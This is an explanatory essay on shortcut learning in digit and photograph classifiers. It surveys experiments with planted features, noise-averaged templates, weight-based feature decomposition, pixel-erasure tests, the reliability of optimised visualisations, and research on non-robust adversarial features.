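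They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A rule based on colour alone would score about 85% in training and 10% in the test. An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% and 17.1%, so it relied mostly on colour. It did much worse than a coin toss in the test because the colour matched the wrong label in 90% of the images.

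Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, a training method that compares the two training sets to look for features for which the same final classifier is best on both. Colour fails this condition because it predicts the label 80% of the time in the first set and 90% in the second, whereas shape is right 75% of the time in both. The method scored 66.9% in the test. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0%, close to the 75% possible from shape.

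The method has not proved reliable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it on a different coloured version of MNIST, where it did no better than ordinary training in any set-up. Removing the colour worked perfectly, but that was easy because the shortcut was already known.

A planted feature can be much smaller than a coloured digit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, added one pixel to the left border of each MNIST training image, at a height that depended on the digit. A ResNet made no errors on these images. When the researchers removed the pixel, the network got 73.8% of the digits wrong. Guessing would get 90% wrong, so the network had learned something about handwriting, but not much. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture, and pairing textures with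 digits at random raised the ResNet's error rate to 87.8%.

They blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which penalises a network by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct digit. Once the pixel alone brings $p$ to 99.99%, the penalty is about 0.0001, so learning to read the digit can reduce it by at most that amount. Their remedy requires a network that keeps all the information in the image. A second classifier tries to identify the digit from the information the main classifier ignores, and training penalises the network when the second classifier succeeds. This pushes evidence about the digit into the information the main classifier uses.

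| Planted feature | Training | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (two classes) | Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Colour (two classes) | Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| None, greyscale (two classes) | Ordinary | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Border pixel (ten digits) | Ordinary, ResNet | 100% | 26.2% |
| Border pixel (ten digits) | Ordinary, invertible network | 100% | 42.9% |
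| Border pixel (ten digits) | Second classifier, invertible network | 99.98% | 65.3% |
| Texture (ten digits) | Ordinary, ResNet | 100% | 12.2% |
| Texture (ten digits) | Ordinary, invertible network | 99.8% | 26.3% |
| Texture (ten digits) | Second classifier, invertible network | 99.5% | 40.0% |

The low bar for 2 is distinctive partly because of its location, and the border pixel also shows that a convolutional network can learn to use location. The ResNet of Jacobsen and colleagues is convolutional, and only the pixel's location distinguished one digit from another. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have learned to sort stars from moons by location, but convolution only makes location harder to use.

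### When one pixel outweighs an aeroplane

In the best-known single-pixel experiment, *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The pixel's position and colour varied slightly around values specific to the class. They then tested two convolutional networks with the pixel as in training, without it, and with the pixel that belonged to another class.

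Accuracy was nearly perfect with the right pixel and close to chance without one, although one of the networks did somewhat better than the other. Accuracy with the wrong pixel was at or below chance. Swapping the pixel is a more informative test than removing it, because removing a feature might hurt a network just by making the image unfamiliar. If swapping the feature makes the network choose the other class, the feature must be influencing the answer.

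Learning from the photographs first did not stop a network from coming to depend on the pixel. One network had already reached nearly 90% accuracy on the unaltered photographs before it trained on the same photographs with the pixel added. Its accuracy then fell to 0% with a wrong pixel and to near chance without a pixel. In another test, only three of the ten classes had a pixel in training. The network learned to recognise the other seven from the photographs, with nearly 90% accuracy, but still depended on the pixel for the three that had one.

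A flat base appears on many 2s but not all, so the closest comparison is an experiment in which the pixel appeared in only some training images. When 90% of them had it, the network was about 70% accurate on images without the pixel, compared with about 90% for a network that had never seen one. Malhotra and colleagues found that this drop in accuracy shrank as the pixel became rarer. By analogy, LeNet could have several ways to recognise a 2 and still rely too much on the base.

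Replacing the network's first layer with fixed filters helped more than standard regularisation. The filters were modelled on cells in the visual cortex and responded to edges and bars at various angles. With filters of the right scale, the single pixel no longer affected the results, though overall accuracy fell. A network limited to such filters can hardly respond to an isolated pixel, but it would respond strongly to bars, so it would be no safer from the patterns in the CPPN images and might even be more sensitive to them.

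### Digits paired with photographs

A shortcut doesn't have to be obscure. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked handwritten digits on photographs, so that every image in one class had a 0 and a car, and every image in the other had a 1 and a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicles were not too difficult to learn.

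When each image has a digit on top of a photograph, shuffling one half among the test images and leaving the other alone shows which half a network uses. If a network depends only on the digits, shuffling the photographs should change nothing, and shuffling the digits should reduce it to guessing. Four different convolutional networks behaved this way. Their logits also stayed essentially the same when the photographs changed, so the networks were just as confident about a 1 on top of a car as about a 1 on top of a truck.

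*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the design to ten digits paired with ten kinds of photograph. After the pairing was broken, the network's answers still matched the digit about 99% of the time.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency of standard training to find simple rules first and then ignore complicated ones. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In artificial data, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time over complicated ones that were always right, and their accuracy settled at about 95%. They also proved that training a network with one hidden layer concentrates on the simple feature in a small artificial problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR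 Model* (2026) adds a proof for another such problem, in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ.

LeNet evidently learned more than a single bar for each digit, because its accuracy is over 99% and no single bar separates 2s from the other digits that well. In the artificial data, by contrast, networks were only as accurate as the simple feature allowed. Bars are simple, however, so simplicity bias could still explain why LeNet relies on them so much.

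The experiment also makes agreement between networks weaker evidence that a feature is genuine. All four architectures relied on the digits, and combining the outputs of separately trained networks did not bring the ignored features into use. Comparing networks guards against the quirks of one network, but not against a bias they all share. When two LeNets give an evolved bar the same label, the bar could be a genuine feature or a shortcut that was easiest for both to learn.

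Whether the digit in these images is a shortcut depends on the task. The upright stroke of the 1 is a shortcut if the label means "truck" but the genuine feature if it means "1", in which case ignoring the truck is correct.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

In ordinary datasets, researchers have to discover a shortcut before they can test for it, but many remedies require the shortcut to be known already. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting networks, and all but one need a label for the suspect feature in addition to the class label. To apply those methods to MNIST, someone would have to record, for instance, whether each handwritten 2 has a flat base, without knowing in advance that this is the right property to record.

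Some newer methods don't use such labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) takes a fully trained network, applies the same alteration to every training image and notes which predictions change. It uses these changes to identify images that go against the shortcut, then gives those images more weight in a second round of training. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 57.3% to 80.8%. With true background labels, accuracy reached 85.8%.

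A network may also use different shortcuts for different images of the same class. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026) maps how much each region of an image contributes to the shortcut and to the real task, then groups images with similar maps. It addresses cases where the regions are diffuse or vary between groups, which averaging over the whole dataset would obscure. This could matter for the 2s, because the network might rely on the base for one style of handwriting and not for another. None of these three studies examined evolved images, and a method that analyses only real images would not detect an off-data response.

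### Does "genuine" only mean "what people use"?

A sceptic could object that this distinction presupposes a human point of view. Geirhos and colleagues say that which solution counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If a network could always tell 1s from 7s by a property that no human reader notices, calling that property a shortcut would seem mere prejudice.

The objection is right that human recognition is a poor standard. Buckner gives the example of birds with an extra type of colour receptor, which can see real and striking contrasts in plumage that looks plain to most people. He was responding to evidence that patterns people cannot read may still help networks classify ordinary images.

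People also overlook useful information they can see. In *Feature blindness* (2022), Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers trained people and networks to classify new kinds of images. The people concentrated on shape and missed many other features, even when those predicted the class better. When several features were predictive, the people learned only one. If "genuine" meant "what people use", a feature could stop being genuine just because the people in an experiment did not notice it.

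Stability offers a standard that does not depend on what viewers notice. Arjovsky and colleagues call it statistically testable. In their strict version, a feature $f$ is stable if the label $y$ has the same average for a given value of $f$ in every set of conditions $e$ and $e'$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f, e\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid f, e'\,].$$

For digits, one could ask new writers to write particular numbers with different pens and on different surfaces, then check whether upright strokes still indicate a 1. The label is the number each writer was asked to write, so nobody has to judge what the result looks like.

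This procedure counts an image as a 1 if its writer meant it as a 1. Another option is to count it as a 1 if readers call it one. Arjovsky and colleagues present both views in a dialogue between two imaginary students. One student regards the pixels as an effect of what the writer had in mind, while the other regards the label as something people produce from the pixels. The two views give the same answer for most handwriting. By either view, the evolved images are not digits, since nobody wrote them and people don't recognise them.

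Stability is a limited definition because somebody has to choose which changes a feature must be stable under. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Coloured MNIST in which colour is stable and the digit is not. Colour would then be the feature to keep if the statistical test were the only criterion. A feature can also be stable without being useful. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a predictor that uses no features is perfectly stable but has little predictive power.

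People therefore still help define a genuine feature, but less than the objection claims. They decide what the classes are and which changes should preserve a digit's identity, such as using a different pen but not turning a 6 upside down. Once they have made those choices, we can measure whether the upright bar keeps predicting a 1, and whether LeNet's output changes with the bar when someone shortens, tilts or erases it in a real digit.

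## Does the network use these patterns on real digits?

An evolved image shows that an upright bar, together with whatever else is in the image, is enough to make LeNet classify it as a 1, but not which features LeNet relies on when it classifies a handwritten 1. For those, the network might depend mainly on the blank space either side of the stroke, or on the ends of the stroke, and only a little on the bar itself.

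### Averaging a million noise images

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) borrows a method from the study of human vision. Psychologists show a person a faint signal buried in random noise, ask which of two signals it was, and repeat this many times with new noise. They average the noise separately for each answer. Noise that happens to resemble one of the signals pushes the person towards that answer, so the averages show which parts of the image influenced the answers.

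Borji and Lin first applied this to a small convolutional network trained to tell 1s from 7s. They mixed each digit $s$ with noise $n$ to make an image $\gamma s + (1-\gamma)n$, and ran about ten million trials. The template is then

$$c = (\bar n^{11} + \bar n^{71}) - (\bar n^{17} + \bar n^{77}),$$

where the first number is the digit in the image, the second is the network's answer, and $\bar n$ is the average noise in those trials. Bright areas in $c$ favour 1 and dark areas favour 7.

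The template was fainter for pure noise ($\gamma = 0$) than for digits mixed with noise ($\gamma = 0.3$), but it had a similar shape. This is some evidence that the network responds to the same pattern whether or not a digit is present. However, an image with $\gamma = 0.3$ is still 70% noise, so it is very different from clean handwriting.

For a network with all ten outputs, pure noise is enough. Borji and Lin fed a million noise images to a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST's test digits correctly, and averaged the images that received each label:

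$$T_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\,\hat y(n_i) = k} n_i.$$

Here $\hat y(n_i)$ is the network's label for noise image $n_i$, and $N_k$ is the number of images labelled $k$. Random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of $N_k$, so an average of 10,000 images has a hundredth of the variation of a single image. Any pixel that consistently influences the label will then stand out.

The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. When Borji and Lin gave the ten averages to the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it classified as a 2. Using only the noise images that the network had classified with high confidence made no significant difference.

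This helps to explain the evolved static. A single noise image labelled 3 looks like any other noise, but the images labelled 3 tend to be slightly brighter where a 3 has ink. A search that keeps whatever raises the score for 3 could strengthen this pattern long before it became visible. At least for this network, the response to noise is related to the shapes of digits, which is evidence against the view that static fools the network only through accidents unrelated to handwriting.

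Most of the noise images were labelled 8. Borji and Lin suggest this may be because an 8 has much in common with other digits. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network never confidently labelled its noise as 8.

### Readable templates and useful templates

If the averages captured how the network classifies handwriting, they should also work as a classifier. Borji and Lin tested this by multiplying each test digit by each of the ten averages, pixel by pixel, adding up the results and choosing the digit whose average gave the largest total. This was right for 25.8% of test digits, compared with 10% for guessing and 99.2% for the network itself.

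They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, which had a test accuracy of 92.46%. Its noise averages did not look like digits, but they classified 47.6% of the test digits correctly, which made them much more useful as templates than the averages people could read.

The result for logistic regression is easier to understand with only two classes. Suppose a linear classifier answers 1 whenever $w \cdot n > 0$, where $w$ is its map of weights. Only the part of the noise that lies along $w$ affects the answer, and everything else averages out. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average image labelled 1 is

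$$\mathbb{E}[\,n \mid w \cdot n > 0\,] = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

which is a scaled copy of the weights. With ten classes it is a mixture of differences between weight maps. These maps need not look like digits, because each weight depends on how much a pixel adds to the evidence from all the others. A pixel in the middle of a stroke may have a small weight if its neighbours already supply the same information.

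A convolutional network has no single weight map for each digit. Its noise averages are at best a linear approximation of its behavior near noise, which may be quite different from its behavior near handwriting. Rectified linear units that are active for noise may be inactive for a clean digit, and then different weights determine the score.

The low figure of 25.8% is also partly due to the crude matching rule, which favours templates with many bright pixels. Under this rule, even the averages of real digits classified only 63.1% of test digits correctly, and the logistic regression weights classified 83.8%. So the readable averages contain some information about real digits, but the experiment can't measure what share of the network's decisions depends on them.

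Borji and Lin also tried noise with more structure. They described the training digits as combinations of small striped patches, extracted the 250 main ways those combinations vary, and mixed these at random to make the noise. The resulting averages looked more like digits and classified 35.5% of test digits correctly. But some of the improvement may have come from the noise itself, since it contained stroke-like shapes taken from MNIST.

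A better check is to see whether the method can find a feature that a network is known to use. Borji and Lin put a 3-by-3-pixel cross in the top left corner of half the 0s in the training set and relabeled those images as 1s. The trained network classified ordinary digits almost perfectly but misclassified 0s with the cross as 1s. The corner with the cross stood out strongly in the network's noise averages. A second network, trained with a different mark on some 8s, gave a similar result.

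White noise can therefore reveal a pattern that changes a network's answers on real digits. But this was an easy case, because hardly any ordinary digit has ink in the corner. An upright bar in the middle of the frame overlaps the strokes of most digits, so a bright band in the average for 1 would be harder to interpret.

### Reading features from the weights

Noise averages treat the network as a black box. With a suitable design, we can instead calculate from the weights exactly which patterns raise each logit. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, did this for digit networks with a bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

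$$h_a = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x).$$

The logit for digit $k$ is a weighted sum of these hidden units. Multiplying out the brackets turns it into a sum over pairs of inputs, which we can write as $x^\top Q_k x$, where the matrix $Q_k$ lists how much each pair counts for or against the digit. We can always make $Q_k$ symmetric without changing the result. A standard theorem of linear algebra then lets us split it into perpendicular patterns $e_i$, called eigenvectors, each with a number $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue:

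$$z_k = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(e_i \cdot x)^2.$$

To find the logit, we measure how well the image matches each pattern, square the match, multiply by the eigenvalue and add up the results. Patterns with positive eigenvalues count as evidence for the digit and those with negative eigenvalues as evidence against it. (In the network of Pearce and colleagues, a linear layer first converts the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, so they mapped the patterns back to pixels to view them.)

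Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative patterns were harder to interpret but included an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. For other digits, the strongest pattern was typically a characteristic piece of curve or something like a whole digit.

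The strongest patterns were also stable across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. Keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, so these patterns must account for nearly all of the network's correct answers on real digits. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the patterns than an evolved image can provide.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known solution. They trained a network to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with black and white swapped. The method found one dominant pattern in the weights, which measured exactly this resemblance.

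The formula applies to every input, so a bilinear network has no separate features for fooling images, but a fooling image can match the usual features in unusual proportions. In an invented example, a 5 has two patterns with eigenvalue 1, one for the top stroke and one for the lower curve. A real 5 matches each with a strength of 2, for a score of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. An image with only an exaggerated top stroke might match the first pattern with a strength of 3 and the second not at all, for a score of 9. This image scores higher than the real 5 by matching a pattern that the network also uses on every real 5.

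Squaring also removes the sign, so a match of −3 contributes 9 as well. Ink exactly where a pattern is negative can count as evidence for a 5, even if no handwritten 5 has ink there. So the same pattern could be a genuine feature for handwriting and also respond to images unlike handwritten digits.

### Readable features, unreadable attacks

Pearce and colleagues found that the features a network used depended on how they trained it, even when the handwriting was the same. Without regularisation, the strongest patterns emphasised odd pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training digits made the patterns look more like digits and reduced the number that mattered. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, also reports that training with noise and weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the features easier to interpret.

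Pearce and colleagues then used the patterns to alter real digits. Simply adding the main pattern for 3 to an image could also activate patterns for other digits, because many of them overlap. They therefore calculated a mask $m_i$ that matches one chosen pattern and cancels out on the other leading ones:

$$e_j \cdot m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

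The pattern for 3 looked like a 3, but the mask did not. Adding such masks to real digits reduced accuracy much more than adding the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network classified the digits as 3 more often. The same happened even with a network trained with noise. An image that looks meaningless can therefore raise a score through a feature that people would recognise, so an unreadable evolved image does not prove that the network lacks readable features.

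In a network trained without noise, a mask that lit only outer-edge pixels with ink in fewer than 1% of digits still changed the network's answers on real digits. These pixels play almost no part in how the network classifies ordinary handwriting. They are the counterpart, in a trained network, of the unused corner pixel in the previous section.

All this applies to a shallow network with no convolutional layers. LeNet's rectified linear units don't allow the same exact decomposition, and its filters process small patches before the network combines them. Researchers have had to experiment on the digits themselves to find out what a convolutional network needs to classify them.

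### How little of a digit is enough?

In *What made you do this?* (2018), Carter, Mueller and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels in a real digit that lets a network give the same answer when the rest are hidden. They hid each pixel by replacing it with its average value over the dataset, so that it carried as little information as possible. Their convolutional network had a test accuracy of 99.1%.

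The search hides pixels one at a time, always choosing the remaining pixel that matters least to the network's confidence, until all are hidden. It then restores them in reverse order until the network again gives the digit at least 70% confidence. The restored pixels are a sufficient set. The search then hides that set and looks for another in the rest of the image. A set can include both ink and blank pixels, since a blank pixel where many digits have ink is also evidence.

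For 4s, the convolutional network mostly relied on unbroken pieces of stroke that made up only a small part of the digit. In one group of sufficient sets, the pixels formed two parallel slanted lines, which Carter and colleagues say never occur in other digits. A second network, which had no convolutional layers but was nearly as accurate (98.3%), needed pixels spread over the whole digit. Pixels that were enough for one network were usually not enough for the other.

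The closest evidence on handwriting for the partial-feature reading is that a convolutional network can identify a real 4 from only some of the strokes the writer drew. Carter and colleagues expect such a network to mistake other written characters that share those strokes for 4s. Something similar seems to happen with the evolved bars.

However, the evolved images reached much higher confidence than the 70% this test requires. If the other nine digits have equal logits, a digit needs a logit lead of only 3.0 to reach 70%, compared with 11.4 to reach 99.99%. A fragment that just passes the test would therefore provide about a quarter of the lead in an evolved image. The test images also don't look like handwriting, since they show a few sharp strokes on a blurred average background.

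*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) added a test for what must be absent from an image for it to keep its label. For each digit, the method looks for a minimal set of existing pixels that keeps the label and a minimal set of new pixels that would change it. It penalises changes that an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce real digits, cannot reproduce well, which keeps the altered images close to handwriting.

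In one example, their network classified an image as a 3 partly because a short horizontal line was missing at the top. Adding the line changed the answer to 5. The blank space around an upright bar could similarly be evidence for a 1. If so, an evolved bar on an otherwise dark background would supply two kinds of evidence, and someone looking for strokes would notice only the bar.

Which strokes matter also depends on which digits the network has to tell apart. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes a method for finding the sets of pixels that contribute most to a network's decisions. For a network that only had to tell 7s from 1s, these included the top bar of the 7. When the task included all ten digits, pixels around the general outline of each digit mattered instead. According to the paper, the top bar no longer identifies a 7 because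 other digits have one too. Similarly, an upright bar should help much more to separate 1s from 0s than from the 4s and 9s that also have a long upright stroke.

### Erasing and adding strokes

The most direct test would edit real digits and measure the logits. An experimenter would erase the bar region from real 1s, add an upright bar to other digits, and record how much the score for 1 changes relative to each rival. If $x$ is a digit and $b$ is the added bar, the effect on 1's lead over digit $j$ is

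$$\Delta_j = \big[z_1(x+b) - z_j(x+b)\big] - \big[z_1(x) - z_j(x)\big].$$

Nobody seems to have published exactly this test for the evolved patterns, but several experiments come close.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) erased parts of 8s to turn them into 3s or 6s. They used a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy and several methods that estimate how much each pixel contributes to each score. For each method, they found the pixels that most strongly favoured 8 over the target digit and erased up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. They then measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits (the difference between their logits).

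DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the digit with its activity on a black image and traces the difference back to the pixels. In the example shown, the erased pixels were those that distinguish an 8 from the target digit. In its creators' test on 1,000 images, erasing the pixels DeepLIFT selected changed the network's output more than erasing those selected by the other methods.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reports a similar experiment on a deeper convolutional network. Its best method for turning 8s into 3s raised the log-odds for 3 by 12.93 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 400,000. Erasing random pixels raised them by 1.41, or about fourfold. The location of the ink therefore matters much more than the amount. But the spread around the larger average was 18.2, so the effect must have varied widely from one digit to another.

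According to *c-Eval* (2019), the DeepLIFT experiments also included turning 9s and 4s into 1s. These cases are the closest to the vertical bar, because a 9 without its loop, or a 4 without its left arm and crossbar, is mostly an upright stroke. An increase in the odds for 1 would show that removing the other strokes helps, but it would not isolate the effect of the upright, because the upright stays in the image throughout.

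Borji and Lin came closer to the second half of the direct test by adding their noise averages to real digits. At the strength they illustrate, the network gave the intended label 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If a tenth of the digits already belonged to the intended class and kept their label, about 12% of the others changed to it. Adding the average of real training digits worked almost every time, but that change is very easy to see.

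Adding the same noise averages to pure noise almost always produced the intended label. But a real digit usually starts with a much larger lead for its own class, so a pattern that changes the logits equally in both cases may change only the label of the noise. The labels therefore cannot establish that the patterns matter in noise but hardly matter on handwriting.

A test of the bars should therefore measure logits and include controls. It should compare each upright bar with the same amount of ink added as a horizontal bar and as scattered dots, and make all three edits on handwritten digits, blank images and evolved images. If the upright bar raised the logit for 1 by about as much on handwriting as on the evolved images, we could conclude that LeNet uses it in both. If it worked only on the evolved images, LeNet would be responding to the bar only in images unlike its training data.

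Removing the pattern would be less informative for 1s than for 2s. Erasing the upright from a 1 leaves an almost blank image, so any competent classifier should change its answer. It would be better to shorten the stroke, tilt it or move it sideways by a few pixels and measure how quickly the score falls. With a 2, one can erase the flat base and compare the result with erasing the same amount of ink from the upper curve. It would also help to test 2s with flat bases separately from those with loops.

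### How far can optimised images be trusted?

Until someone runs such a test, the evolved images remain the main evidence about the bars. Many researchers use optimised images like these, including ones made by gradient ascent, to explain what a network detects. Two studies of photograph classifiers tested whether such explanations are reliable.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 features in a ResNet-50 and tested whether people could identify them from synthesised images. Some features were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Others were textures applied to the whole image, and others were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it label the image "cicada". The researchers made images with nine methods and showed people the ten best from each. The 1,000 participants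 had to pick the planted feature from eight options.

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any single method. Showing people images from all nine methods together gave the best result, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The task was also fairly easy, because the right answer was always on the list. Casper and colleagues point out that planted features also tend to be unusually strong.

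How a method represented images made a large difference. Images made to activate the target class's output were among the most helpful when drawn by CPPNs and among the least helpful when built from waves. This is mildly encouraging for the evolved digit images, which also came from CPPNs, although the CPPN images in this test were not evolved and the planted features were in photographs. The result also shows that one kind of search can fail to display a feature clearly even when the feature is in the network.

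No method worked for the textures, even though they changed the network's answer in 82% to 100% of images. A feature can therefore strongly affect the network's answers on real photographs and still be unrecognisable in the optimised images. Even if people see only a low bar in the evolved 2s, LeNet might depend just as much on the upper curve of a real 2.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, considered the opposite error, in which an optimised image shows something the network doesn't use on real inputs. They built networks to have this fault. One contained a small detector that distinguished photographs from optimised images with 99.49% accuracy. The network's outputs worked as usual for photographs, but for optimised images the detector switched them to an unrelated pattern, so visualising an output could produce the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy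 on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody planted such a switch in LeNet, but ordinary training might have produced something similar. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this in an unmodified photograph classifier, Inception-V1. They took an optimised image for each class and compared the activity it caused in each layer with the activity real photographs caused. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

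Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore processed the optimised images and the photographs in largely different ways before giving the same answer, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how it processes photographs.

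They also prove that the highest-scoring image alone is not enough to determine how a network responds to other inputs. For example, a linear digit classifier's score is $b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each pixel $x_i$ must lie between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring image makes every pixel with a positive weight white and every other pixel black. A pixel with a weight of 5 and a pixel with a weight of 0.001 are therefore both white, though the first affects the score 5,000 times as much. Knowing the difference between the highest and lowest scores would add only the sum of the weights' absolute values, not how that sum is distributed among the pixels.

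The theorem is more severe for neural networks in general. Knowing the highest- and lowest-scoring images and their scores does not guarantee that anyone could predict whether a new image will score closer to the maximum or the minimum. This result concerns the worst case, so in practice the images can still suggest what to look for. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis.

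Repeating their comparison of layers on LeNet would take very little work. One would run real 1s, other real digits and evolved 1s through the network and compare the activity after each convolution and in the 500 units before the output. The comparison should include plain upright bars drawn by hand, because an evolved image might differ from a real 1 mainly in its background. If the bars activated the same units as handwritten 1s but the evolved images did not, the visible bar would probably be a real feature of the digit, and something else in the evolved images would cause much of the difference. Results from Inception-V1 are a poor guide to what LeNet would show, since LeNet has far fewer layers and a digit has much less detail than a photograph.

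## Can patterns people cannot read still predict the class?

Something other than the visible bar may raise LeNet's score for an evolved image, and people cannot make out anything in the evolved static. The network's response could be an accident of its weights, or it could come from a pattern that people cannot see but that occurs in real handwriting and helps to identify digits. Most of the evidence about such patterns comes from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to real images.

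### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations often work by changing properties of an image that really do predict its class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

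$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \geq \rho,$$

which means that $f$ tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still predicts the class after the most harmful change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, usually all changes below a certain size:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

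A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class in ordinary images, but small changes to an image can cancel or reverse the feature's link with the label.

We can calculate the difference for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights $w_i$. If each pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst change lowers $y\,f(x)$ by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ (ignoring the limits at black and white). As an invented example, suppose one feature for telling 2s from 3s has a usefulness of 0.9 and gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 40 pixels along the flat base. Another has a usefulness of 0.3 and gives weights of 0.1 or −0.1 to 500 pixels in a pattern that looks random. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first feature's usefulness falls by 0.2 to 0.7, so it remains a good guide. The second feature's falls by 5 to −4.7, so it now strongly favours the wrong digit.

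The broad, bright bars that CPPNs draw would probably count as robust features, so non-robust features are a more likely explanation for the evolved static than for the bars. But a robust feature is not necessarily genuine. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour is robust because no small change to the image turns a red digit green, yet it stops predicting the label when the experimenter changes the colouring rule.

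### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each photograph in CIFAR-10. They used a normally trained network to calculate a small perturbation that made this network choose the target, then labelled the altered photograph with the target class. To a person, an altered picture of a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

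With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the originals and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, the figures were 87.9% for the new network and 96.6% for the one trained on the originals.

With random targets, the network might still learn from features people can see. A perturbation towards "cat" might add a faint trace of something visible, such as the outline of a cat's ears. The rest of the picture is unrelated to the random label, so even a faint trace could teach the network about cats. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features of this kind could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in such an experiment.

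Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version that closes this loophole. They gave all photographs of one class the same wrong target, so that every dog might get the label "horse". The visible features then predict the wrong label during training, so a network that relied on them would call an ordinary dog a horse. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

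This would explain why adversarial images made for one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the pictures with fixed wrong targets. The original network's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from these pictures.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations may not be essential. He trained a new network on unaltered images that a first network had misclassified, using its wrong answers as the labels, and the new network could also classify ordinary test images. The wrong labels can reveal what the first network learned. If it calls a horse on a green background a frog, that label links green with frogs, and the new network can learn the link.

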